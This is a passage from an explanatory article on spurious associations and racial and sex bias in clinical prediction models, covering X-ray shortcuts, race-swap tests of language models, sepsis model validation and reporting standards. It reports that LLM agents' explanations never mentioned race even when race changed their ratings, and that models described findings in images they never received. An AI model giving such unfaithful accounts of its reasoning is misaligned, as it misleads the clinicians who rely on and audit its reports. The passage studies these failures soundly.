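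Brown and colleagues deal with this by defining a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable. In the original effusion data, models that encoded age more weakly were slightly fairer and somewhat less accurate, so two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether to accept the change. A shortcut can also look useful if the test images contain the same spurious association as the training images. Users therefore need to combine the test with medical knowledge of why age or sex is associated with the disease, and preferably with images from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a model for breast cancer should rely on sex as much as the true effect of sex justifies.

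### Removing race from the features

Researchers can also subtract a patient characteristic from a network's features and see whether its answers get worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* for six large, general-purpose image models and ten findings in the Boston X-rays. For each of 24 characteristics, they estimated the part of the features that a weighted sum could predict from the characteristic, removed it, and retrained the last layer.

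| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it from the features | Average loss of AUC for detecting findings after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, but their performance barely depended on it. It depended much more on heart failure, which was harder to recognise. That is reasonable, since heart failure causes several of the findings visible on a chest X-ray. The AUC still differed by an average of 0.069 between racial groups, about 46 times the drop in AUC from removing race. Removing three characteristics closely related to the findings, including heart failure and age, did not narrow the gaps by sex or age.

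This is good evidence that a model can strongly encode a characteristic without using it heavily, but Kim and colleagues removed only the simplest traces of each characteristic. A more flexible program could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A complete network might use those remaining traces in ways the study's simple last layer could not.

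The small loss of AUC is also compatible with the shortcuts that Brown and colleagues found. If a network lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, it would rank the patients within each racial group as before, but more sick Black patients would fall below a shared cut-off and go undetected. Researchers who measure only the AUC can miss this, so they also need to check error rates at the cut-off the hospital will use.

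Recent work also tries to find where in an image a shortcut lies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the image regions that most influence three networks: the one being tested, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise sex. If the tested network relies on the same regions as the sex network, and the balanced one does not, those regions may contain the shortcut. This evidence is only correlational, but a radiologist can use it to choose which regions to examine.

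### Swapping one word in a case

A counterfactual swap gives a language model the same written case twice, for example with "a 47-year-old Black male" changed to "a 47-year-old White male", and compares the answers. The logic is the same as in the 1999 catheterisation experiment, but a swap can change only that one word, while two actors always differ in other ways too. The method doesn't carry over to X-rays, because nobody can change the patient's race in an X-ray without altering the rest of the image.

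Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so the same case can get different answers even when its wording doesn't change. Researchers therefore repeat each case and count the changes in each direction. If a model recommends more urgent care for the Black patient 50 times and for the White patient 50 times, the stated race may have made no difference. A split of 80 to 20 is much harder to explain by chance.

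Early studies of chatbots mostly looked for false claims. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, about subjects such as kidney function and lung capacity. All four sometimes repeated discredited racial claims, including ones used to justify the old race adjustments. In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, almost always made the patient Black when asked to invent a typical case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but the model greatly exaggerated the difference. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now historical. A model can also answer a question about race correctly and still treat patients differently in ordinary cases.

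In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary emergency department cases, half real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions. One version had no social description, and the other 31 each added a different one, such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine models, some with freely available weights and some commercial, produced more than 1.7 million answers.

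The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich, while for poorer patients they often recommended basic tests or none. Some groups were therefore at risk of too much treatment and others of too little, so a single average across all kinds of care would have hidden part of the problem.

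*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) summarises a 2026 audit of gender bias by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, in which one model changed its urgency rating in about 12% of cases, with about twice as many changes in one direction as in the other. The paper also cites work by Ethan Zhang showing that bias can persist after explicit labels are removed, because other details in the record act as proxies.

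### Teams of language models

Some developers now have several copies of a language model, called agents, discuss a case before deciding, hoping that the agents will correct one another's mistakes. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also corrects differences in how the agents rate patients of different races. They wrote several versions of 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. Five agents, all running the same model, first rated the urgency of each case independently. Over two rounds, they then read other agents' ratings and revised their own. A final step combined the five answers into a decision.

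The researchers used five model families (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and four team structures. In one structure, every agent read all the others' answers. In another, the agents formed a ring and each read its two neighbours' answers. In a third, they formed a chain and each read only the previous agent's answer, and in the last they communicated through a central agent. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations three times. The agents gave the Black version more urgent care on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no average difference in the other three.

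The difference was small. Emergency staff rate urgency from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for those who can safely wait. The gap between the versions averaged 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, depending on the combination. For Qwen3 with every agent reading all the others, the 360 pairs of decisions divided as follows:

- more urgent for the Black version: 23
- more urgent for the White version: 6
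- the same: 331

The average gap is therefore (23 − 6) / 360 ≈ 0.047 of a level, equivalent to moving about five in every hundred patients up one level. Hispanic and Asian versions also tended to get slightly more urgent ratings than White ones.

The consistency is more impressive than the size, but the 60 runs all used the same 120 cases from one source, so they are not independent. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, which may behave differently.

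Discussion between agents can hide a difference in how they rate patients. In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure and had once had a cardiac arrest. All five agents rated the White version at level 3. Three rated the Black version at level 2 and two at level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, so the team was unanimous on each version but rated them one level apart. Someone who read only one of the discussions would have found nothing wrong with it. In a separate test, two of the models had to explain their answers. None of the 1,983 explanations from runs where the two versions ended with different ratings mentioned race.

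The results for sex were less clear. One model, Qwen3, showed no difference between men and women in its final decisions, but during discussions through a central agent, its recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases, each time in favour of the male version. Ten cases from one model are too few to establish a general pattern.

#### Attempts to remove the difference

Wang and colleagues first told the final step to ignore race, then tried removing race from its copy of the case. Neither approach reduced the gap consistently or changed it by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the final step still read ratings from agents that had been told the patient's race. The researchers also tried warning every agent about stereotypes and asking it to set them aside. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and Phi-4's average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. The warning may have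 made the agents pay more attention to race, but the study did not test why it failed.

The method that worked gave each agent a different version of the patient's case: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The final step received the version without race. When every agent could read all the others' answers, the gap after discussion between the agents with the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap between the ordinary teams' decisions. In the chain, where no agent read all the answers, the method left a gap in two models and made it larger in three.

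Those percentages measure only disagreement inside the team. The team's final decision cannot depend on the patient's actual race, because every patient is presented in the same five versions. Wang and colleagues also tested two much simpler methods, removing race from every agent's input and averaging the decisions for the different versions. Both eliminated the gap by design, with about the same accuracy. The researchers argue that the more complicated method could still help when other details reveal a patient's race, but their experiment did not include such cases. Where race has no legitimate use in a decision, removing it from the start looks like the better choice.

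### What a difference under a swap shows

If race is irrelevant to a decision, at most one of two different answers to the same case can be the best. Swapping the patient's race does not show which answer is wrong. For example, two hypothetical models might each be given 100 cases, of which 20 need level 2 and 80 need level 3, and each might move five patients up a level when the case says "Black".

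| | Rated level 2 in the White version | Rated level 2 in the Black version | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 who need it | 20 who need it | Five White patients wait too long |
| Model B | 20 who need it | 20 who need it and 5 who do not | Five Black patients get needlessly urgent care |

Both models have a gap of 0.05 levels, but they need opposite corrections. Lowering the Black patients' ratings would fix model B, but in model A it would make five more patients wait too long.

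To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know what care each patient should have had. Wang and colleagues had the hospital's urgency rating for 60 of their cases. Single agents' ratings differed from the hospital's by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, many times the racial gap, and most models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital did. In four of the five models, the answers for the Black version were on average slightly closer to the hospital's, because rating that version as more urgent partly offset this tendency. The hospital's rating is also imperfect, since the staff who assigned it could see the patient. Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements, which addresses correct care more directly but depends on which doctors are asked.

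Some differences are also appropriate. A model is right to suggest a pregnancy test for a 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain and not for a man with the same symptoms. Race can be a reason to offer a sickle cell test, under the conditions discussed in the previous section. Swapping an attribute shows whether the answer depends on it, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether that dependence is justified.

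A model can give the same answer when a patient's race label is changed and still be unfair. If nurses record severe pain less often for Black patients, as in the previous section's example, changing the label does not restore the missing entries.

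## How can a spurious association be found before a model is used?

A counterfactual swap tests one detail that somebody already suspects. Before a hospital adopts a model, it also needs to look for cues that nobody has thought of. For example, a hypothetical hospital wants a score that warns nurses when a ward patient is getting dangerously worse. Its developers have records of 10,000 stays, 500 of which ended in an unplanned transfer to intensive care or in death. Their first version has an AUC of 0.91 on held-out stays, but a score with that AUC could be anywhere from very useful to nearly useless.

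### Checks on paper

The developers should first write down the decision that the score will support. Here, an intensive care nurse will visit every patient whose score passes a threshold, so the score must identify patients whom the ward staff have not yet noticed, early enough for a visit to help. If the hospital only wanted to predict how many intensive care beds it would need tomorrow, it would not matter whether the staff had already noticed these patients.

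A causal diagram then shows where the label and the inputs come from:

illness → nurse's concern → extra tests

illness → deterioration → transfer to intensive care ← free bed

The second line shows a problem with the label, which partly measures whether intensive care had a free bed. A patient who gets worse on a night when the unit is full may stay on the ward, survive and be labelled stable.

The choice of label can substantially change how well a model appears to perform. Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the current sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, on 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three definitions was used, and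 the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

A label can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a definition of sepsis that developers often use as the label. An alert three hours before that label would therefore arrive, on average, four hours after the clinicians would have acted.

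The last check that can be done on paper is to remove inputs that staff record after the outcome, such as a note written on arrival in intensive care, and inputs that exist because someone is already worried about the patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the second kind can inflate a model's measured performance. They tested Epic's first sepsis model repeatedly on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

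| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or related tests before the patient met the definition. Part of the fall in AUC may come from the method, since an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data and fewer chances to produce a high score. Even so, doctors learn nothing new from a model that does no better than guessing until they act.

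Epic's current model seems less dependent on such orders, though the evidence is mixed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at four hospital systems when they excluded predictions made after the first order that suggested sepsis. But Dutta and colleagues found that it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

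When the developers of the invented score remove requests for intensive care beds, consultation notes and lactate orders from its inputs, the AUC drops from 0.91 to 0.86. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well the score predicts without relying on the staff's concern, though the developers can't be sure they have found every trace of it.

### Checks on the data

#### A baseline without clinical information

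A simple way to look for leftover traces is to train a second model that gets no clinical information at all. For images, it might get only the hospital and the scanner. For records, it might get the ward, the hour and the number of tests. In the invented hospital, ordinary blood results are still among the inputs, and each has a time stamp. Staff drew blood between midnight and 5 am from 300 of the 500 patients who deteriorated (60%) and from 950 of the other 9,500 (10%). A baseline that knows only this has

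AUC = 0.6 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.75

with ties again counting as half. An AUC of 0.75 without any information about the patient's body is a bad sign when the full score reaches only 0.86. It does not prove that the score uses the time stamps, only that it could. A baseline close to 0.5 would be reassuring about the cues it included and about no others.

The mix of patients can inflate an AUC in the same way as a mix of hospitals. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 among admitted patients. Much of the higher figure therefore came from distinguishing patients who were well enough to go home from those who were not, which doctors were already doing.

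#### Hiding what should matter

Developers can also hide the clinically relevant inputs and measure how much accuracy falls. They shuffle the vital signs and blood results among patients but leave the wards and times in place. If the AUC falls only from 0.86 to 0.80, the score hardly depends on the patient's condition. If it falls to 0.55, the score does depend on those values, but it may still use them badly. With X-rays, for instance, hiding the lungs also hides any traces the scanner left in that part of the image, so accuracy may fall because those traces are gone.

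Models that take both text and images have done badly on this test. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which leading models answered questions about images they had not received. On medical tests, they reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy. At that rate, a model that gets 70% right with the images would get 69% right without them.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public practice questions of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, after removing every image. It then outscored both the leading models and radiologists. The wording of a question can reveal what is on the X-ray. For example, asking which lung has fluid around it reveals that there is fluid. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays, although these results don't show that the leading models ignore an X-ray when they get one. Anyone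 choosing a model by its test score should also ask for its score with blank images.

#### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the feature cannot plausibly affect. Suppose patients with a recorded flu vaccination deteriorate 30% less often than others, and the score has learned this association. The developers can check whether the same patients also have fewer fractures, which a flu vaccine should not prevent. If they have 25% fewer, the vaccination record probably marks people who are healthier or better cared for. The low rate of death by homicide among women who took estrogen was the same kind of evidence.

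A negative control detects only the confounders that it shares with the real outcome. If vaccinated patients had fractures as often as unvaccinated patients, the two groups could still differ in something that affects the lungs and not the bones, such as smoking. A feature that fails the control can sometimes still be used. The score may use vaccination as a sign of general health, as long as nobody expects vaccinating patients on the ward to prevent deterioration.

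#### Balancing a suspected cue

Once the developers suspect that the score relies on whether a blood test was taken at night, they can build a test set in which night-time tests are equally common among patients who deteriorated and patients who stayed stable. They take 200 patients who deteriorated after a night-time test and 200 who deteriorated without one, then 950 stable patients with a night-time test and 950 without. In this set, the time stamp alone has an AUC of 0.5. If the score's AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.70 on this set, the score was probably relying on the time.

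Some of that fall may come from a harder mix of patients. Stable patients who had blood drawn at night are sicker than other stable patients, so they are harder for any score to distinguish from patients who deteriorated. To estimate how much of the fall this explains, the developers can train a version without time stamps and test it on the same balanced set. If its AUC is also about 0.70, the mix of patients may explain the drop. If its AUC is clearly higher, the original score was relying on the cue.

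#### Results for each group, with their uncertainty

For each group of patients, the developers should report calibration and the share of deteriorations that the score misses at the chosen threshold. Few teams report anything similar for the large imaging models that hospitals may soon use. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of 705 studies (1.4%).

Suppose the score misses 12 of 40 deteriorations among Black patients (30%) and 88 of 400 among White patients (22%). The gap is 8 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a miss rate 7 points lower for Black patients to one 23 points higher. The hospital could correctly report "no significant difference", but readers would learn almost nothing about whether the score is safe for Black patients. The hospital needs more cases to find out, perhaps by pooling records with other hospitals.

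Counting repeated predictions for the same patient as independent results can hide this uncertainty. A score that updates every 15 minutes produces many predictions per patient, with a median of 93 at the Michigan hospital that Wong and colleagues studied. If the developers treated 93 predictions for each of the 40 Black patients as 3,720 independent results, the margin of error on the 30% would shrink from 14 points to 1.5, although the number of patients had not changed. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of mistake is widespread in research on surgical video, where thousands of frames can come from one operation. Its experiments showed that the mistake can change which of several algorithms ranks first.

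### What explanation methods can reveal

Developers often try to find out what a model relies on by using software to explain its predictions. A widely used method for records is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the deterioration score gives an average patient a risk of 5%. The predicted risk is 15% given only that a patient had blood drawn at night, 10% given only that the heart rate is high, and 30% given both.

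The blood test adds 10 points if it is added first (5% to 15%) and 20 if it is added second (10% to 30%), so SHAP assigns it the average, 15 points. By the same calculation, the heart rate gets 10. Together they account for the 25-point difference between the average patient and this one.

Those values describe the score correctly, but they do not mean that the blood test put the patient in danger or that cancelling it would help. Applied to the old pneumonia models, SHAP would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This was true of the models, but it would have been a very bad reason to send patients home. When two inputs carry the same information, two equally accurate scores can rely on different ones, and their SHAP values will then differ even though the disease is the same.

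Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Achara and colleagues point out that researchers usually inspect them one image at a time and assume that a person could see the shortcut. This assumption holds for a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not for a patient's sex or a scanner's texture, which may be spread across the whole image. A map that highlights the lungs therefore doesn't show that the network ignored sex or scanner texture.

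Explanations that language models write about their own answers deserve even less trust. Leading models have described in detail findings in images they were never given.

These methods are still useful for finding possible spurious associations. If SHAP gives a large value to the hour of a blood test, the developers know to balance the data by that hour next.

### Training a shortcut out of a model

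Developers cannot delete a patient's sex from an X-ray the way they can easily delete time stamps from a record. They can instead try to train a network to separate the signs of disease from cues such as sex. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans.

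The researchers deliberately gave each network a strong shortcut. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and 95% of the training images showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. For the eye scans, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated image noise. They then tested the networks on the ordinary test images, on a balanced set and on a set with the link between shortcut and disease reversed.

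Several of the methods reduce each image to four numbers, two for the disease and two for the cue. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × dependence between the two pairs of numbers

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they measure dependence. Rebalancing is much simpler and just repeats the rare images, such as those of women with fluid, until they are no longer rare.

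| Training method | AUC, ordinary X-rays | AUC, X-rays with the link reversed | AUC, eye scans with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Penalty for encoding the cue | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

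Müller and Berens favour combining distance correlation with rebalancing. The eye-scan results support this, but on the X-rays, where the cue occurred naturally, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01, much less than the variation between repeated runs. A simple classifier could recover sex from the combination's features 54% of the time, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone and 85% after ordinary training, but this difference may not matter to patients, since a network can encode sex without using it. Mutual information worked about as well as the combination, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes instead of 3.

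The benchmark gives little help with a shortcut that nobody has identified, because every method needed a label for the cue on each training image. Each experiment also had only one cue, but real networks may switch to another shortcut when the first is removed. The gains were smaller when the link in the training data was weaker than 95%, as many real links are.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) deals with two cues at once, though developers still have to name both in advance. The task was to tell younger from older people by brain scan, and the cues were sex and whether the scan came from a German or a British study. An ordinary network was right 96% of the time when the cues were related to age as they had been in training, and 27% of the time when the researchers reversed that relationship. The paper's method scored 84% and 83%, and rebalancing scored 92% and 82%. A hospital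 that tested the networks only on data like the training set would have picked the ordinary one.

### Testing at other hospitals

External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place or time, and it can expose local habits that nobody thought to include in a baseline. Some loss of accuracy is normal. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, found that the AUC on outside patients was no higher than the original in nearly every study that reported both. In one study, the original AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 in one outside group and 0.80 in another.

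#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold for alerts, it identified a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to patients.

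Later tests gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across sites. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan institute IHPI, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a warning.

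Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* with the fair point that most of the pooled studies had tested first-generation models. The company released a new sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can train further on its own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 visits.

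| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at all four sites, but the second row shows that each hospital needs its own threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model's scores are unreliable that early. If these patients are included, the 60% at Michigan becomes 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all cases, although doctors had probably recognised many of the early cases without the model.

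All four sites had also trained the model on their own past patients, so the study supports Epic's local training procedure but does not show how the model would perform at a hospital that skipped it.

#### Why a shared bias can pass every site

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups deteriorate at every hospital in the country. At each hospital, staff notice and record 90% of these cases in the first group but only 60% in the second, perhaps because many patients in the second group do not speak the staff's language. The records then show deterioration in 9% of the first group and 6% of the second. A score trained at one hospital will predict these rates, and it will look accurate when tested on any other hospital's records. Yet at every hospital, 40 of every 1,000 patients in the second group deteriorate but are labelled as not deteriorating.

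The sepsis studies have this weakness. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis is counted as not having it. They found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with sepsis rates. But that comparison used the same label, so it would have missed a group whose sepsis more often goes untreated. To find such patients, clinicians would have to read a random sample of records, including those of patients with low scores.

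Outside data can also be less independent than they look. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, another 2026 review, warns that researchers have trained and tested many sepsis models on the same few public databases. A model may perform well on these databases because of practices particular to the hospitals that supplied the data. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger result when they tested Duke University's sepsis model in a community health system's emergency departments and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. This is good evidence that the model does not depend on routines specific to Duke, but weaker evidence that it does not depend on routines the two systems share.

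### Silent running

The invented hospital next runs its score silently for several months, calculating it in real time without showing it to doctors or nurses. This catches practical faults that old records can't reveal, such as a blood result that reaches the software two hours late. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes used to judge them.

Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's model in this way from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Half of the correct alerts would have come at least 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

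Wong and colleagues could not run the model silently, because their hospitals relied on sepsis alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help get the patient recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from an old one. This is partly reassuring, but the total could stay the same while doctors ordered more tests for flagged patients and fewer for others.

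A successful silent run shows that the score can identify the right patients in time, but not whether nurses will respond to the alerts or whether their visits will help.

### Randomised trials

To learn whether the score helps patients, the hospital has to compare similar patients with and without it. It could show the alerts on half of its wards, chosen at random, and hide them on the rest. An accurate model may still fail to help patients. Reinke and colleagues describe software that improved the detection of bowel polyps in earlier tests. In a randomised trial in community practice, the software did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer. It also made the procedure longer and produced more irrelevant findings.

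Some alerts help patients. In 2022 Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a sepsis alert among about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alert got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients, and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

Trials that measure deaths have to be very large. For the usual standards of evidence, the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is roughly

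n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average death rate and d is the difference that the trial should detect. If the score lowers deaths on the wards from 2.0% to 1.8%, then n = 16 × 0.019 × 0.981 / 0.002² ≈ 75,000. Randomising whole wards requires more still, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines. Many hospitals will have to join a larger trial or settle for a quicker measure, such as the time until a doctor sees the patient.

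A trial tests what happens when people use the score, but it doesn't show why the score's predictions work. A score that relied mostly on night-time blood tests could still save lives if its alerts brought help sooner, but the benefit would last only as long as the hospital drew blood in the same way.

### Monitoring

After the trial, the hospital needs to watch the inputs as well as the results. Suppose it decides to draw blood from every ward patient at 4 am so doctors have the results by morning. The share of patients with a night-time test jumps from 12.5% to nearly 100%. A model that still used the time stamp would raise almost every patient's risk score, and alerts would rise sharply within a day. A weekly chart of each input would show the cause long before the hospital had recorded enough deaths or transfers to measure accuracy again.

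Because staff act on the alerts, the hospital needs the same record of alerts and responses that it would need for retraining. If doctors are still unsure whether alerts near the threshold are worth acting on, the hospital could also hide a few of those alerts at random, with an ethics committee's approval. It could then compare the patients whose alerts were hidden with similar patients whose alerts were visible to see whether the score was still helping.

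## What do reporting standards and law now require?

Most of the checks the invented hospital ran are voluntary. Many journals ask researchers to follow reporting standards, which list what a paper about a model should contain. The laws that bind hospitals, software companies and device makers mainly concern discrimination, disclosure and product safety.

### Standards for prediction models

In 2024, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. In 2025, Karel Moons and colleagues published PROBAST+AI, which helps readers judge such papers through 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. STANDING Together, an international project, issued 29 recommendations in late 2024 for people who publish or use health datasets.

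Under TRIPOD+AI, authors are asked to report why they chose the outcome and whether they assessed it in the same way across social groups. The developers of the cost-based risk score could truthfully have reported that they did assess it in the same way, since billing systems record every patient's spending in the same way, but spending was the wrong label. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (CARE-CPM; Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) extends the original PROBAST to judge racial equity and addresses the choice of label more directly. Reviewers who use it check whether the label is a proxy that could carry bias, and its notes give health care cost as an example.

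Reviewers who use PROBAST+AI also check whether staff will have every input when they need the prediction, and whether any input is part of the outcome's definition. They would catch a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders both as an input and to define sepsis, but could still pass one that relies on lactate orders, which are available in time but show that a doctor is already worried.

TRIPOD+AI calls for studies to report results for patient groups with confidence intervals. This would reveal the wide interval for Black patients in the invented hospital. STANDING Together recommends that dataset publishers describe who is missing and how people were assigned to categories, which would reveal that clerks had filled in the race field. It also recommends that data users identify the groups a model might harm and test the model on them.

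None of the three requires researchers to test a model at another hospital. Researchers who test only on patients from the original hospital can still satisfy TRIPOD+AI, as long as they make this clear.

### Guidance on race, ancestry and sex

In guidance published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2021, Annette Flanagin and colleagues ask authors to state who classified participants by race or ethnicity, which categories were available and why the study recorded them. They treat race and ethnicity as social categories. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, went further in 2023. They recommended that genetics researchers stop using race as a proxy for genetic variation and stop assigning ancestry labels based on race. In a second report, in 2024, they advised biomedical researchers to work out what race stands for in their study, such as discrimination or exposure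 to pollution, and to measure that where possible. This advice addresses the main weakness of the old race adjustments, but it is not binding.

CARE-CPM advises against using race in any model with a causal aim. For a model that only predicts, it asks developers to give a clear reason for including race, and better calibration could be a sufficient reason. An earlier draft included a separate question about whether race stood in for something developers could measure more accurately. The nine experts who rated the draft questions disagreed about this one the most, and the final list of ten does not include it as a separate question.

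Siddique and colleagues tried the tool on four models, including the Pooled Cohort Equations, which American doctors use to estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke. These equations already had a high risk of bias under the original PROBAST, so the new questions did not change the rating. They did highlight that the equations for Black patients were based on a small number of cases, and that there were no specific equations for Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients. The researchers had not yet tested whether different reviewers would give the same answers.

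The main standard for sex and gender is SAGER, which Shirin Heidari and colleagues published in 2016. Authors who follow it distinguish sex from gender, justify leaving out either sex, and report results by sex whether or not they find a difference. These practices address the exclusion of women from drug trials and the habit of publishing only striking sex differences. But separate results for men and women misled doctors about aspirin and stroke, so authors still need to test for interaction.

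### How often published models comply

Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on prediction models built with machine learning. The median paper reported about 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Using the original PROBAST, the team judged 87% of the analyses to be at high risk of bias.

Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metrics, such as the gap between groups in missed cases, in 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, though some papers compared the AUC between sexes or races. In 18 of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the participants came from one group. This often leaves too few people in other groups for a useful test, though it is not a fault in itself, since more than half of the US population also belongs to one group.

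Both surveys show that publishing a checklist is not enough to make researchers follow it. They covered papers published before TRIPOD+AI, so they don't measure whether the newer standards have helped.

### American discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most American hospitals. A 2024 regulation applied this to clinical software and formulas. The relevant section, 45 CFR 92.210, is reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It has three parts:

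- A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of tools that support decisions about patient care.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
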